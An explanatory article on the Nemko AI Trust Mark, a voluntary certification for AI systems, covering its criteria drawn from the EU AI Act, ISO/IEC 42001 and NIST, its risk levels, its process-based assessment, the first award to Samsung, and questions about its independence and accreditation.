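# The Nemko AI Trust Mark: what it certifies, how it is awarded and who holds it

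## Who issues the mark and which rules it draws on

The AI Trust Mark is a voluntary certification for AI systems and products that contain AI. Nemko Digital, the Dutch unit of the Norwegian testing and certification group Nemko, developed the mark and sells it. Nemko checks how a company develops and manages its AI, using criteria it compiled from the EU's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and a US framework for managing AI risk. Nearly all public information about the mark comes from Nemko.

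### Nemko and Nemko Digital

Nemko began in 1933 as Norges Elektriske Materiellkontroll, whose initials gave the group its name. It ran mandatory safety tests on electrical equipment and approved it for the Norwegian market. Around 1990, Norway adopted European product-safety rules and dropped compulsory approval. According to Nemko's *Resource Center*, the institution then became a self-owned foundation, which has a council drawn from industry, consumer associations and utilities and still owns the operating company. Nemko's *Our history* recounts that the private company began in January 1991 with half the staff and half the capital of its predecessor, and had to sell to customers for the first time.

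Certification firms like Nemko earn their money by charging manufacturers for laboratory tests, certificates, the periodic checks that keep a certificate valid, and help with approvals abroad (Nemko's network covers more than 150 countries). The company being examined pays, but the certificate is useful only if retailers, importers and authorities trust it. A firm that passed every applicant would please its clients for a while, but its certificates would eventually become worthless. Nemko's 2025 sustainability statement accordingly lists the integrity of testing and certification among its "license-to-operate" topics. This incentive to be strict works best where bad certificates are exposed, as when an approved appliance catches fire, but a weak risk-management procedure behind an AI product may never be exposed so clearly.

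Nemko Digital is much younger. Nemko's August 2024 newsletter item *AI assurance services for Digital Trust* reported that Nemko had recently incorporated it in the Netherlands to help companies with digital regulation through learning material, webinars and workshops. Within a year it was also offering gap analyses, staff training, help setting up an AI management system, and the AI Trust Mark.

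Advice and certification therefore come from the same group. In *AI Trust Mark*, a set of webinar slides for prospective customers, Fernández and Beck (2025) laid out an eight-month "compliance as-a service" plan in which experts meet the client, comment on its work under each criterion and support it until it receives the mark and afterwards. According to a note on the same slide, Nemko Group remains the conformity assessment body, so the parent, not the advisory unit, is responsible for the assessment. The presenters' roles reflect that division, as Mónica Fernández headed AI assurance at Nemko Digital and Stuart Beck oversaw the group's product certification bodies. The split offers some protection against consultants assessing their own work, though both fees go to the same owner.

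### Certification, accreditation and notified bodies

The maker of an electric kettle can declare it safe itself, or a laboratory can examine the kettle against a published safety standard and then allow the maker to print the laboratory's mark on the base. The second route is third-party certification, a written statement by a body independent of both maker and buyer that something meets set requirements. Conformity assessment is the wider term for any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, including the maker's own checks.

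A buyer who relies on a certification mark has to trust the certification body instead of the maker. Accreditation is meant to support that trust. A national authority examines the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a given scheme. Accreditation covers only that scheme, so a firm accredited for electrical appliances is not automatically accredited for AI. Neither the webinar slides nor the product page, Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, mentions an accreditation for the AI Trust Mark.

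A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by law. For example, a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a hospital infusion pump in the EU without a notified body's certificate. A kettle manufacturer can declare conformity with the EU's electrical safety rules and apply the CE marking without involving one, so a laboratory's mark on a kettle is optional.

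The AI Trust Mark is an additional mark that does not replace a legally required assessment. Nemko Digital's summary of an April 2025 webinar described it as third-party validation, which is accurate in so far as Nemko neither makes nor buys the product. Fernández and Beck told customers that companies required to show compliance with a specific AI regulation need an additional verification step with an accredited body after obtaining the mark.

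### What the three frameworks govern

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the first international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation directs its development and use of AI. An auditor who certifies a company against it checks whether the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The certificate applies to the company, so a buyer cannot infer from it that any one product is accurate or fair.

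The AI Act is a law, and most of its duties apply to individual systems placed on the EU market or put into use there. A company can therefore sell one system with heavy obligations and another with none. Most obligations fall on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, while the deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI RMF) is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and each organisation decides how far to apply them.

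Nemko justifies combining the three frameworks by the difference between ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company-wide management system, and the AI Act, which sets legal requirements for a single system. *Nemko's Trust Mark bridges the gap* (Fernández, 2025), a slide deck introducing the scheme, places the mark between the two. Nemko takes the ISO/IEC 42001 processes that matter for a product and checks them for that product as it goes to market. This addresses a real gap, since a company can have excellent procedures on paper and skip them for a product it is rushing out. But earning the mark does not give a company an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or complete an assessment under the AI Act. Nemko's phrase "aligned with", which it uses for all three frameworks, refers to the source of the criteria.

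### The AI Act's risk tiers and conformity routes

The Act sorts AI by risk. It prohibits some practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but subject to extensive duties on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Chatbots and image generators are mostly subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The many other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no specific obligations. General-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different systems, have separate rules.

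A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, hiring, credit scoring, education and several other fields. The second is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I (such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys) and must undergo third-party assessment under that law.

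The second category matters most to a certifier whose customers make electronics, and the EU narrowed it in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes AI that serves solely for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also excludes products that need outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference. A connected washing machine whose AI only chooses the programme would thus normally stay outside the high-risk class, and its maker would have no legal assessment for which the AI Trust Mark could prepare it. Nemko offers such makers a commercial reason to seek the mark. *The AI Trust Mark* (Fernández Peñalver, 2026) argues that providers of low-risk AI also face customers who expect evidence of responsible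 practice.

Article 43 provides two basic routes to conformity for high-risk systems. Under internal control, the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider itself verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and confirms that the design process matches that documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests of its own, and under certain conditions it can demand access to the trained model. Nemko leaves direct model testing out of the AI Trust Mark, so on this point the mark requires less than the Annex VII route can.

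The route depends on the kind of system. For biometrics, a provider that has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. A provider that has not applied them in full must use a notified body. All other Annex III uses follow internal control, so the provider of a CV-screening tool for employers does its own assessment before putting the tool on the market.

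AI in Annex I products follows the procedure of the product law concerned, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. This rule is in Article 43(3), which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, leaving Article 43(1) and (2) unchanged. Under the new wording, a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets it assess itself using harmonised standards, it may still do so if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies under the existing product laws may also assess the AI if they already meet certain of the Act's conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Commission's *Article 43* page carried a notice that its text did not yet include the amendments,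 but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks them in the full Act.

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards translate them into things an engineer can do and an auditor can check. Under Article 40, these standards have legal weight once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes a presumption that a provider following a cited standard complies with the requirements it covers. Authorities can still challenge the provider, but they start from that presumption. A private scheme doesn't confer it, however closely the scheme's owner has followed the Act. Nemko also wrote its criteria before the standards were ready, and Fernández promised updates to the high-risk criteria as information about the standards emerged.

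The late standards are also a main reason the high-risk rules were postponed. The rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union cited delays in standards and in the national authorities that have to run the system, and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit of a type and model is lawfully on sale before the deadline, later units of the same design are exempt too.

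The delay gives companies longer to prepare, and for a while the voluntary AI Trust Mark faces no competition from a legal certificate. But the mark is valid for two years, so one issued in 2025 expires before the rules for AI in products begin to apply.

### From the Korean memorandum to the 2025 agreement

The mark draws heavily on European law, but its first market was South Korea. The timeline on Fernández's slides begins with Korean demand and requests from global electronics companies, and ends with the EU market. In November 2024 Nemko signed a memorandum of understanding with the Korean Standards Association (KSA), which runs a domestic AI certification called AI+. According to Nemko Digital's *KSA & Nemko Bringing AI Trust to Korea’s Fast-Growing AI Ambitions* (2025), the two agreed to respond jointly to new AI regulation, develop testing and certification methods together and explore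 business models.

In March 2025, the partners presented the mark to Korean business leaders at a joint seminar during the AI & Cyber Summit in Seoul. The general introduction followed on 8 April. *Global AI trust certification* (Fernández Peñalver, 2025), published that day, called the Seoul event a "soft launch" ahead of the worldwide release and reported strong interest from medical-device and conversational-AI companies.

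On 26 June 2025 Nemko announced from Seoul a further agreement with KSA, which KSA's chairman, Dong-min Moon, and Nemko's chief executive, Per Ove Øyberg, had marked with a signing ceremony. The agreement moved the partnership from exploration to sales. The partners would build certification programmes ready for industry and offer advice and testing, starting with leading Korean manufacturers before approaching medium-sized ones. Samsung later became the first holder of the mark. Nemko's accounts of the scheme's progress that summer differ slightly. In July Nemko Digital wrote that steps remained to bring it to market, while Nemko's *Strategic agreement to commercialize the AI Trust Mark* (2025), published on 1 August, described it as "in full operation".

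Korean press reports date the programme to 2024, which fits if they count from the November memorandum, when the cooperation on certification began. The earliest public presentation of the mark that Nemko mentions is the Seoul seminar four months later.

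## What Nemko's documents say the mark certifies

The AI Trust Mark certifies that a company has certain processes and documents in place for a particular AI system. Nemko judges them against nine criteria, which Fernández and Beck listed on their June 2025 slides. The first seven have the same titles as Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, in the same order, and the other two correspond to Articles 17 and 72. Those nine articles apply only to high-risk systems, but Nemko also uses a lighter form of the criteria for other systems.

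### The nine criteria

Nemko's public descriptions of the evidence are short and scattered. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark in Practice*, a summary of a November 2025 webinar, is the most concrete. Fernández Peñalver's launch article and the report on Fernández and Beck's June webinar fill most of the gaps. Together they ask a company for the following:

| Criterion | Evidence | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
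| Risk management system | A written policy and process for identifying and reducing risks | Article 9 |
| Data and data governance | Sound practices for training, validation and test data; records of data sources; privacy procedures | Article 10 |
| Technical documentation | Records of the system's design, functions and compliance measures | Article 11 |
| Record-keeping | Records of the system's operation and decisions that can support later monitoring | Article 12 |
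| Transparency to deployers | Instructions for use that let a deployer monitor the system | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Procedures that let people intervene, in keeping with the system's risks | Article 14 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The company's own test procedures and results, matched to the risks it has identified | Article 15 |
| Quality management system | Quality controls across the AI life cycle, in line with ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 |
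| Post-market monitoring | Arrangements for tracking performance and detecting misuse after sale | Article 72 |

Most of this evidence is documents the company wrote itself, and the assessor has to decide whether they suit the product. Fernández and Beck told the June webinar that for human oversight, Nemko checks whether the procedures fit the system's intended use and the risks identified during development. A tool that adjusts washing machines remotely might need a technician who can cancel a command, while a CV-screening tool would need a recruiter with the time and authority to overrule a ranking. For post-market monitoring, Nemko also considers foreseeable misuse.

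Much therefore depends on the company's risk assessment. If the company overlooks a risk, it will probably not test for it, assign anyone to watch for it or monitor it after sale, but its documents will still be consistent with one another. Nemko's partial safeguard is the AI impact assessment, which must cover the whole life cycle and the effects on vulnerable groups.

The criteria's titles match the Act more closely than their content does. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. Nemko checks whether the company has processes for achieving this. Good processes make a good system more likely, but a company can follow them and still produce one that performs badly.

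Some of Nemko's public lists have fewer than nine items. Nemko Digital's product page lists only the first seven, omitting quality management and post-market monitoring. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark Webinar Key Takeaways*, from April 2025, lists eight, omitting record-keeping. The product page's omissions may be deliberate, because its seven items are the Act's requirements for the system itself, while quality management and post-market monitoring are duties of the provider. Another possible reason is that quality management does not apply at every level. In Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark Webinar Transcript*, Fernández said that Nemko "often" looks at it, especially for high-risk systems.

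Two of Nemko's frameworks also differ on quality management. Nemko ties the criterion to ISO/IEC 42001, but the quality management system that the AI Act requires has a separate European standard, EN 18286. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, companies can combine EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001. A company that follows only ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore have more to do under Article 17 of the Act.

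The full criteria are not public. Beck said in June 2025 that Nemko writes them into the scheme requirements, which it gives to applicants at the start of the process. According to Fernández and Beck's slides, the scheme has guidance documents, standard assessment procedures and separate requirements for each risk category. Outsiders can see only the title of each criterion and a few lines about it, which is too little to tell how much evidence is enough or what would make a product fail.

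### Risk levels and notation

Before assessing a system, Nemko assigns it a risk level: R1 (low), R2 (limited, which some of its documents call medium) or R3 (high). Higher levels have more requirements. Nemko says the levels align with the AI Act's tiers, but it keeps its own criteria so that the scheme can adapt to other rules.

Nemko's method of classification also differs somewhat from the Act's. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and the product laws that cover them. According to Nemko Digital's case study on Samsung, Nemko considered the system's purpose, AI methods, autonomy, safety implications and data sensitivity. A company may also seek certification at a higher level than the one Nemko assigns, so an R3 mark does not prove that a system is legally high-risk. The company may not seek a lower level, which prevents the maker of hiring software from choosing an easy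 R1 assessment, provided that Nemko has classified the software correctly.

Classification is harder for products with several AI features. The November 2025 webinar gave the example of a surveillance camera that runs several kinds of video analysis. Some of Nemko's criteria apply to every feature and others only to high-risk ones, such as biometric identification. The public descriptions do not specify which level the camera as a whole would carry.

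Two-letter codes can follow the level. Fernández and Beck defined five: dm for data management, mm for model monitoring, rm for risk management, tr for transparency and ms for the quality management system. Their example, "R1 dm mm", means a low-risk system whose data management and model monitoring Nemko has also validated. Fernández had said in April 2025 that when the provider of a low-risk system wants to exceed the minimum on data, Nemko checks the provider against the data requirements for high-risk systems and records the result in the notation, the documentation and its database.

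On an R1 mark, the codes mostly indicate that a company did more than the minimum. A missing rm does not necessarily mean that the company has no risk management, since it may have met only the minimum. The code mm refers to the company's arrangements for monitoring its model, not to monitoring by Nemko. There is no code for human oversight or for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a low-risk provider that exceeds the requirements in those areas cannot show it in the notation. Nemko has left room to add codes later.

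Nemko makes two claims about what R3 covers. Its case study states that the R3 requirements cover the full set of AI Act obligations for high-risk systems. Fernández made a narrower claim on her 2025 slides, that the R3 criteria are "fully aligned" with the Act's requirements for such systems. In the Act, those requirements are the rules for the system in Articles 8 to 15. The obligations also require a provider to complete the conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register most Annex III systems and report serious incidents to the authorities. None of these duties has a heading among the nine criteria, and Nemko's process diagram places part of incident management outside the core scope. Deployers, who can also apply for the mark, have different duties.

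Fernández's narrower claim is more plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without the full criteria. It can also go out of date. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendment to the Act simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. Criteria from 2025 could therefore now require more of some of these companies than the law does.

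According to the case study, Nemko's requirements for R1 and R2 go beyond the Act in several areas. This is almost certainly true, because the Act requires so little at those levels. For example, it doesn't require the provider of a retailer's chatbot to have a written risk-management process, so Nemko would exceed it by requiring any such process. The claim therefore doesn't show how strict the R1 and R2 criteria are.

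### What a process assessment can reveal about bias

At the April 2025 webinar, an attendee asked whether the evaluation would detect bias that the company had not detected, documented or foreseen. Fernández answered that Nemko checks whether the provider has processes for detecting and mitigating bias, but that Nemko does not test for bias itself.

Suppose a company seeks an R3 mark for a CV-screening tool. It tested the tool on 2,000 past applications, half of them from women, and the tool shortlisted 300 men and 285 women. The selection rate for women is 95% of the rate for men, well above the company's minimum of 80%. Nemko's assessor can read the test plan, check that the company chose the minimum before running the test, interview the engineers and see what they did when an earlier version failed. The assessor can then reasonably conclude that the company looks for bias between men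 and women and acts on what it finds.

Suppose that 200 of the applicants were over 55 and that the tool shortlisted 30 of them. Their selection rate is 15%, about half the 31% for everyone else, but the company never compared age groups. An alert assessor might notice that the risk assessment omits age and ask for another test, since age discrimination is a familiar problem in hiring. A less familiar pattern, such as low scores for CVs translated from another language, would probably go unnoticed, because finding it requires running the tool. The assessor also cannot tell from the documents whether the company calculated its figures correctly, or whether they hold for an employer whose applicants differ from the test sample.

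The assessment evidence that Nemko Digital described in November 2025 includes the applicant's own test results for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nemko reads these results and asks whether the tests address the right risks, but it does not produce any results of its own.

A reasonable argument for working this way is that developers update AI systems often, so the results of an outside test may not apply to the next version, while a company that tests every release properly will keep finding problems. But this depends on the company's tests being good, and the most direct way to check them is to repeat some.

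### Whether the mark now includes testing

Nemko's product page says the mark confirms that a product "is in compliance with regulations, ethical AI practices, and industry best practices". Nemko also promises independent verification that AI systems meet "the highest standards of safety". But the same page says the assessment excludes direct tests of model performance, including bias, accuracy and explainability. It also excludes full penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a product, although cybersecurity is one of the criteria. Without such tests, Nemko can confirm that a company takes safety seriously, but it has little basis for saying that the product meets the highest standards.

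Nemko consistently excluded direct testing from the assessment throughout 2025. The April webinar, the June slides and the November summary all describe an assessment of processes. Nemko left open the possibility of adding testing, since the slides said it was "initially" excluded and the product page says Nemko is exploring internal testing.

Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark, Testing & Independent Assurance*, which was online in September 2026, instead describes the mark as certifying a specific AI system "based on independent testing against trust and compliance criteria". The testing covers robustness, fairness, transparency, security and human oversight, depending on the system's use and risk level.

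Nemko may have added model testing to the scheme by then. It may also be using the word loosely, since an assessor would examine human oversight largely through procedures and interviews. Or the page may mix the mark with other services, since it also lists bias testing, adversarial testing and explainability assessments as separate items alongside AI Trust Mark certification. The page was clearly unfinished, with only the placeholder "[answer]" under the questions of who performs the independent assurance and how often a holder must renew the mark.

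The other recent documents suggest that the scope has not changed. In June 2026 Fernández Peñalver described the mark as assurance that an organisation has implemented governance processes, risk controls, transparency measures and accountability mechanisms, and did not mention model testing. The Samsung case study claims that the assessment validates how the system functions "within the real service context", but it describes KSA gathering evidence through on-site interviews and document reviews. No public scheme document confirms whether the scope has changed. The available evidence better supports the reading that the mark still covers processes, and there is little doubt that this is true of marks issued under the 2025 scope.

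### Legal effect under the AI Act

Many potential customers want the mark because of the AI Act. In a poll at the June 2025 webinar, 93% of respondents chose regulatory alignment as their main reason for seeking it, and the other 7% chose market position and customer trust. Fernández and Beck did not report how many people voted.

The mark gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider can gain that presumption by following harmonised standards under Article 40, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, or common specifications that the Commission adopts under Article 41. Under Article 42, a certificate can create a presumption only for the cybersecurity requirements, and only if it belongs to a recognised scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The AI Trust Mark fits none of these provisions. The provider of an R3 system can show Nemko's report to an authority as evidence,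 but the authority may disagree with it.

Nemko acknowledges part of this when it tells companies covered by a specific AI regulation that a further check by an accredited body "will be necessary". That overstates what the AI Act requires, since providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves. Fernández Peñalver's launch article says more accurately that such verification "may be required".

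The November 2025 summary has a similar problem. It says that conformity assessment for high-risk systems "will generally require a Notified Body", with some exceptions. Annex III systems generally do not require one, and biometrics are the only exception. The statement is closer to the truth for AI in Annex I products, where the product law often requires outside assessment. Nemko's traditional customers make physical products, which may explain the generalisation, but a software company could wrongly conclude that it must pay for an assessment it can lawfully do itself.

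The mark can still help a company prepare. Nemko Digital suggests using the evidence gathered for it in either conformity route, which is sensible because both routes draw on much the same documents. But a notified body cannot simply adopt Nemko's conclusions. Under Article 34 the body is responsible for verifying conformity, and under Article 33 any subcontractor it uses must meet the same requirements for independence and competence.

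Nemko also wants to do this legally required work. In April 2025 Beck told the webinar that the AI Trust Mark "isn't accredited at this time", which he attributed to how quickly the rules were changing. By November Nemko was in the process of becoming a notified body under the AI Act. Designation would cover Nemko's legal assessments but would not make the AI Trust Mark one of them. Article 31 forbids notified bodies to engage in any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy services. Nemko Digital sells advice on the same requirements that a notified body assesses, so if designated, Nemko would have to show that this advice does not compromise its assessments.

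## How an assessment runs and who has received the mark

Nemko awards the AI Trust Mark in three steps. It sets the system's risk level, checks the company's processes and documents against the criteria for that level, and has a reviewer validate the result before it issues a certificate and a report. Nemko does a short check after one year and a reassessment after two. Samsung Electronics received the first mark in March 2026, for a service that monitors home appliances remotely, and is the only holder Nemko names in its announcements. Nemko Digital both supported Samsung and issued the certificate, so it is unclear how independent the assessment was.

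### From application to certificate

Nemko first determines whether the applicant is the system's provider or its deployer, then sets the risk level. The applicant receives a report with findings and recommendations, and can also get a signed statement of the risk level. Some companies stop there. At Nemko Digital's April 2025 webinar, Fernández said that many clients had only wanted to know their risk level and have a third party confirm it.

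The main assessment consists of interviews and document reviews. Fernández Peñalver wrote in her launch article that these identify gaps, which the applicant has to close before Nemko issues the mark. For instance, an applicant whose instructions for use omit the conditions in which the system is unreliable can rewrite them. Certifiers commonly work this way, and it gives companies a reason to improve. But the certificate looks the same for a company that has had sound processes for years and one that wrote them down last month.

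The required evidence seems to have grown during 2025. In April, Fernández offered the AI impact assessment as an optional addition to the mark, along with help on monitoring plans and supplier agreements. By November, Nemko Digital listed it first among the things an applicant must document.

The last step before the certificate is validation by "an independent reviewer", according to Fernández's 2025 slides. Nemko has not explained who this reviewer is, either in the slides or in its webinars. In product certification, the reviewer is usually a colleague who took no part in the evaluation. That colleague can catch a careless or overly friendly assessor, but has the same employer and the same interest in keeping the customer.

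A successful applicant receives the mark and a final report on where it complies, what it does well and what it should improve. Nemko does not publish the report, so a buyer who wants those details has to ask the holder. According to the transcript in Nemko Digital's *Webinar Report*, Beck told the June 2025 webinar that Nemko publishes the names of successful companies and keeps everything else confidential. Nemko has a procedure for appeals and disputes, but its public descriptions do not specify whether a consumer or a competitor could use it to challenge someone else's mark.

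### Time, cost and renewal

Nemko Digital's product page lists typical durations, from initial assessment to certificate, of 4 to 8 weeks for low-risk systems, 8 to 10 for medium-risk and 10 to 12 for high-risk. The time depends on the system's complexity and how quickly the company can gather its documents.

Companies that are not ready can buy the advisory service, which Fernández also presented as an option for those unsure whether they want the mark. Fernández and Beck gave an example plan lasting eight months. If that is realistic, building the processes takes much more effort than checking them.

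Nemko does not state a fee for the mark on its product page, on its slides or in its webinars. The closest indication of price is a promotion for the November 2025 webinar, in which Nemko Digital offered two participants a free AI Act risk assessment "valued at thousands of dollars". That assessment roughly corresponds to the first step, so the whole process presumably costs more. Nemko also invites startups to apply, but they may not recover the cost if their product is low-risk and has modest sales.

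The mark is valid for two years. After the first year, Nemko briefly checks for relevant changes to the system and confirms that the processes are still in place. The holder can also add product types or move to a newer version of the mark at that point. The reassessment after two years is larger than this check but smaller than the original assessment, and it includes any criteria that Nemko has added because of new regulation.

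A company could retrain a fault-detection model several times in the year between checks, and Nemko's public descriptions mention no duty to report such updates. During that year, the mark depends on the holder following its own procedures for testing changes. Nemko did examine those procedures, which gives some basis for relying on them, but a company under pressure to release an update is the most likely to skip them.

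### The Samsung award

Samsung's Home Appliance Remote Management service detects faults that owners are unlikely to notice. Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, described three of its functions:

- It predicts refrigerant leaks from compressor and temperature-sensor data in air conditioners and refrigerators.
- It infers from a refrigerator's internal temperature and cooling pattern that the door is slightly open, even when the door sensor registers nothing.
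- It forecasts the loss of performance when oil and dust build up on an air conditioner's heat exchanger.

A human adviser uses the analysis to give the customer a diagnosis. Samsung offers the service in about 120 countries.

These functions are mostly harmless. A wrong forecast about dust leads to an unnecessary cleaning. But according to Nemko Digital's case study, authorised technicians can also adjust an appliance's software remotely. A mistaken or malicious command might stop a freezer full of food, and a security flaw could affect many homes at once. The criteria on human oversight and cybersecurity therefore probably matter more for the remote access than for the predictions.

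Samsung Electronics' remote diagnosis service for home appliances received the mark on 16 March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea*. It also received KSA's own AI+ certificate. Nemko and KSA held a ceremony in Seoul on 18 March, which Nemko Digital's *Nemko & KSA Award Korea's First AI Trust Mark and AI+ Certification* (2026) described as marking their first joint certification in Korea.

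Nemko Digital analysed the service and set its risk level. KSA then interviewed staff on site and reviewed documents to confirm that Samsung had put its processes into practice, and Nemko Digital issued the certificate. Nemko Korea, the group's local office, coordinated the two organisations and their certification procedures. The on-site interviews are a strength of the assessment because they can reveal that staff don't follow a written procedure.

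Nemko's announcements make the result sound broader than it was. In March, Nemko Digital wrote that the certification confirmed the system meets international standards in performance, reliability, transparency and governance. Nemko's *The first certification of AI granted* (2026) repeated this claim. But as Nemko described the AI Trust Mark throughout 2025, the assessor does not test performance. The claim fits the AI+ certificate better, since Digital Today reported that the service scored well on its AI model's performance in that assessment. Readers of a joint announcement could easily attribute KSA's findings to the AI Trust Mark.

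Nemko also does not say in these announcements how demanding the assessment was. The case study, its web version and the two press articles all omit the service's risk level, its notation and the final report. Fault prediction for refrigerators suggests R1 or R2, but Samsung could have chosen a higher level with much stricter requirements.

This omission is odd because Beck said in April 2025 that Nemko wanted the notation to qualify the mark by letting people see what the assessment covered. Publishing "R1" or "R2" would not obviously reveal a commercial secret. Samsung may show the notation on the certificate or to business customers who ask, but a consumer who reads about the first award cannot find out what Nemko validated.

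If the two years run from March 2026, Samsung's mark expires in March 2028, a few months before the AI Act's rules for AI in products apply.

### Whether the assessment was independent

Nemko presents the mark as the judgement of an independent third party. Its stated safeguards are sensible: applicants learn the criteria in advance, technical experts follow standard methods, someone else validates the result, and customers can appeal. Fernández and Beck's slides list Nemko Group as the conformity assessment body. The group's certification business has decades of experience with such rules.

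In the Samsung case study, however, Nemko Digital issued the certificate, not its parent company. Nemko Digital writes that it "supported" Samsung throughout certification, and that Samsung engaged it and KSA both to conduct an independent assessment and to guide the system through the process. The case study's diagram labels the middle step "Evidence collection and guidance" and lists workshops, trainings and consultations alongside interviews and questionnaires. Nemko Digital's webinar slides, *EU AI Act & Omnibus* (2026), contain almost the same diagram for a service that helps companies comply with the AI Act, but there the middle step is labelled "Gap analysis and guidance".

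ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, prohibits a certification body and any company it controls from providing consultancy to the body's certification clients. Consultancy here means taking part in the design, production or operation of what the body certifies. The standard separately prohibits advice on a client's management system if the scheme evaluates that system. If a related company outside the certifier's control gives the advice, that company's staff may not take part in the review or the certification decision. A certifier also may not market its certification as linked to a consultant's services.

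Whether Nemko Digital's work for Samsung would break these rules depends on what "supported" means. Any certifier may report a problem, such as an oversight procedure that does not name anyone who can cancel a remote command. It may also explain the requirements or give general training. But if a Nemko assessor drafted the missing procedure for Samsung, Nemko would be certifying its own work. The case study is marketing material, and "supported" may only mean that Nemko guided Samsung through the paperwork.

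The advisory service is harder to defend because its plan sells expert feedback together with the award of the mark. That is hard to reconcile with the standard's rule on marketing, even if Nemko Group makes the final decision. The public record does not show whether Samsung bought this service.

KSA's involvement helps somewhat, since a separate organisation gathered the evidence on site. But KSA is also Nemko's commercial partner, and the two plan to offer advice together, including what Nemko called "regulatory response consulting". KSA therefore has its own reasons to want the first prominent applicant to succeed.

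Nemko could settle much of this by publishing who assessed Samsung, who reviewed the assessment, who made the decision, and whether any of them had advised Samsung before. In September 2026, the entry in Nemko Digital's FAQ on who performs the assurance was still a placeholder.

### Accreditation and notified-body status

An outside accreditation body would normally check such arrangements. Nemko does not cite ISO/IEC 17065 in its slides, webinars or product page for the mark. At the April 2025 webinar where Beck acknowledged that the scheme had no accreditation, an attendee asked when Nemko intended to become an accredited laboratory for AI standards. Beck replied that regulators were still working out their procedures, and that Nemko would seek the necessary accreditations once there was a clear roadmap. Nemko has not reported any accreditation in its 2026 announcements about the mark.

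This was a fair answer in early 2025, but other certifiers have since moved ahead on legally required assessments. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced the first accreditation for AI biometric systems under the AI Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, announced a temporary accreditation in the same field from the Dutch accreditation body. Biometrics was a natural place to start because providers of biometric systems may need a notified body. Neither accreditation affects voluntary marks, but both show that a certifier could get accredited while the rules were still changing.

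Nemko was in the process of becoming a notified body in November 2025, but it is unclear whether it has finished. Its announcements about the mark in March, May and June 2026 do not mention a designation, nor do its slides from April. Nemko had probably not obtained the designation by June, because a company that sells preparation for a notified body's assessment would have good reason to mention that it could also perform one. Customers can check the public list of notified bodies, which the European Commission must keep up to date under *Article 35*.

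### How many companies hold the mark

Nemko launched the mark in April 2025 and issued the first certificate about eleven months later. In June 2026 Fernández Peñalver confirmed that Samsung was the first holder anywhere and added that other organisations "have begun following the same path". She did not name them, and they may have received the mark or only applied for it. She also said that organisations in Taiwan, China and Europe were "exploring" independent assurance, which is even weaker evidence that they hold the mark.

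In a November 2025 webinar, Nemko used three examples to show how to set a risk level: a chatbot that answers questions about student admissions, an air conditioner that adjusts its own airflow and a surveillance camera with several AI features. These do not count as holders of the mark. Samsung's mark was the first, so none of the three had one at the time.

A public register would show how many holders the mark has. At both 2025 webinars on the launch of the mark, Nemko promised that people would be able to check holders online, and its April summary listed a public database among the scheme's distinctive features. On 1 December 2026, however, the certificate search in Nemko's Resource Center covered four schemes, for the Nordic countries, Germany, the United States and Canada, but not the AI Trust Mark. Even if it did cover the mark, the search would be little help in counting holders,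 because it requires two search terms and only confirms that a particular certificate is authentic.

One named holder is a small number for a group that reports 7,000 customers in 80 countries. This does not show that the scheme has failed, because the first certificate was less than nine months old in early December 2026 and the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules gave companies a reason to wait. Some holders may have the mark and prefer not to announce it, though that would be strange when its main purpose is publicity.

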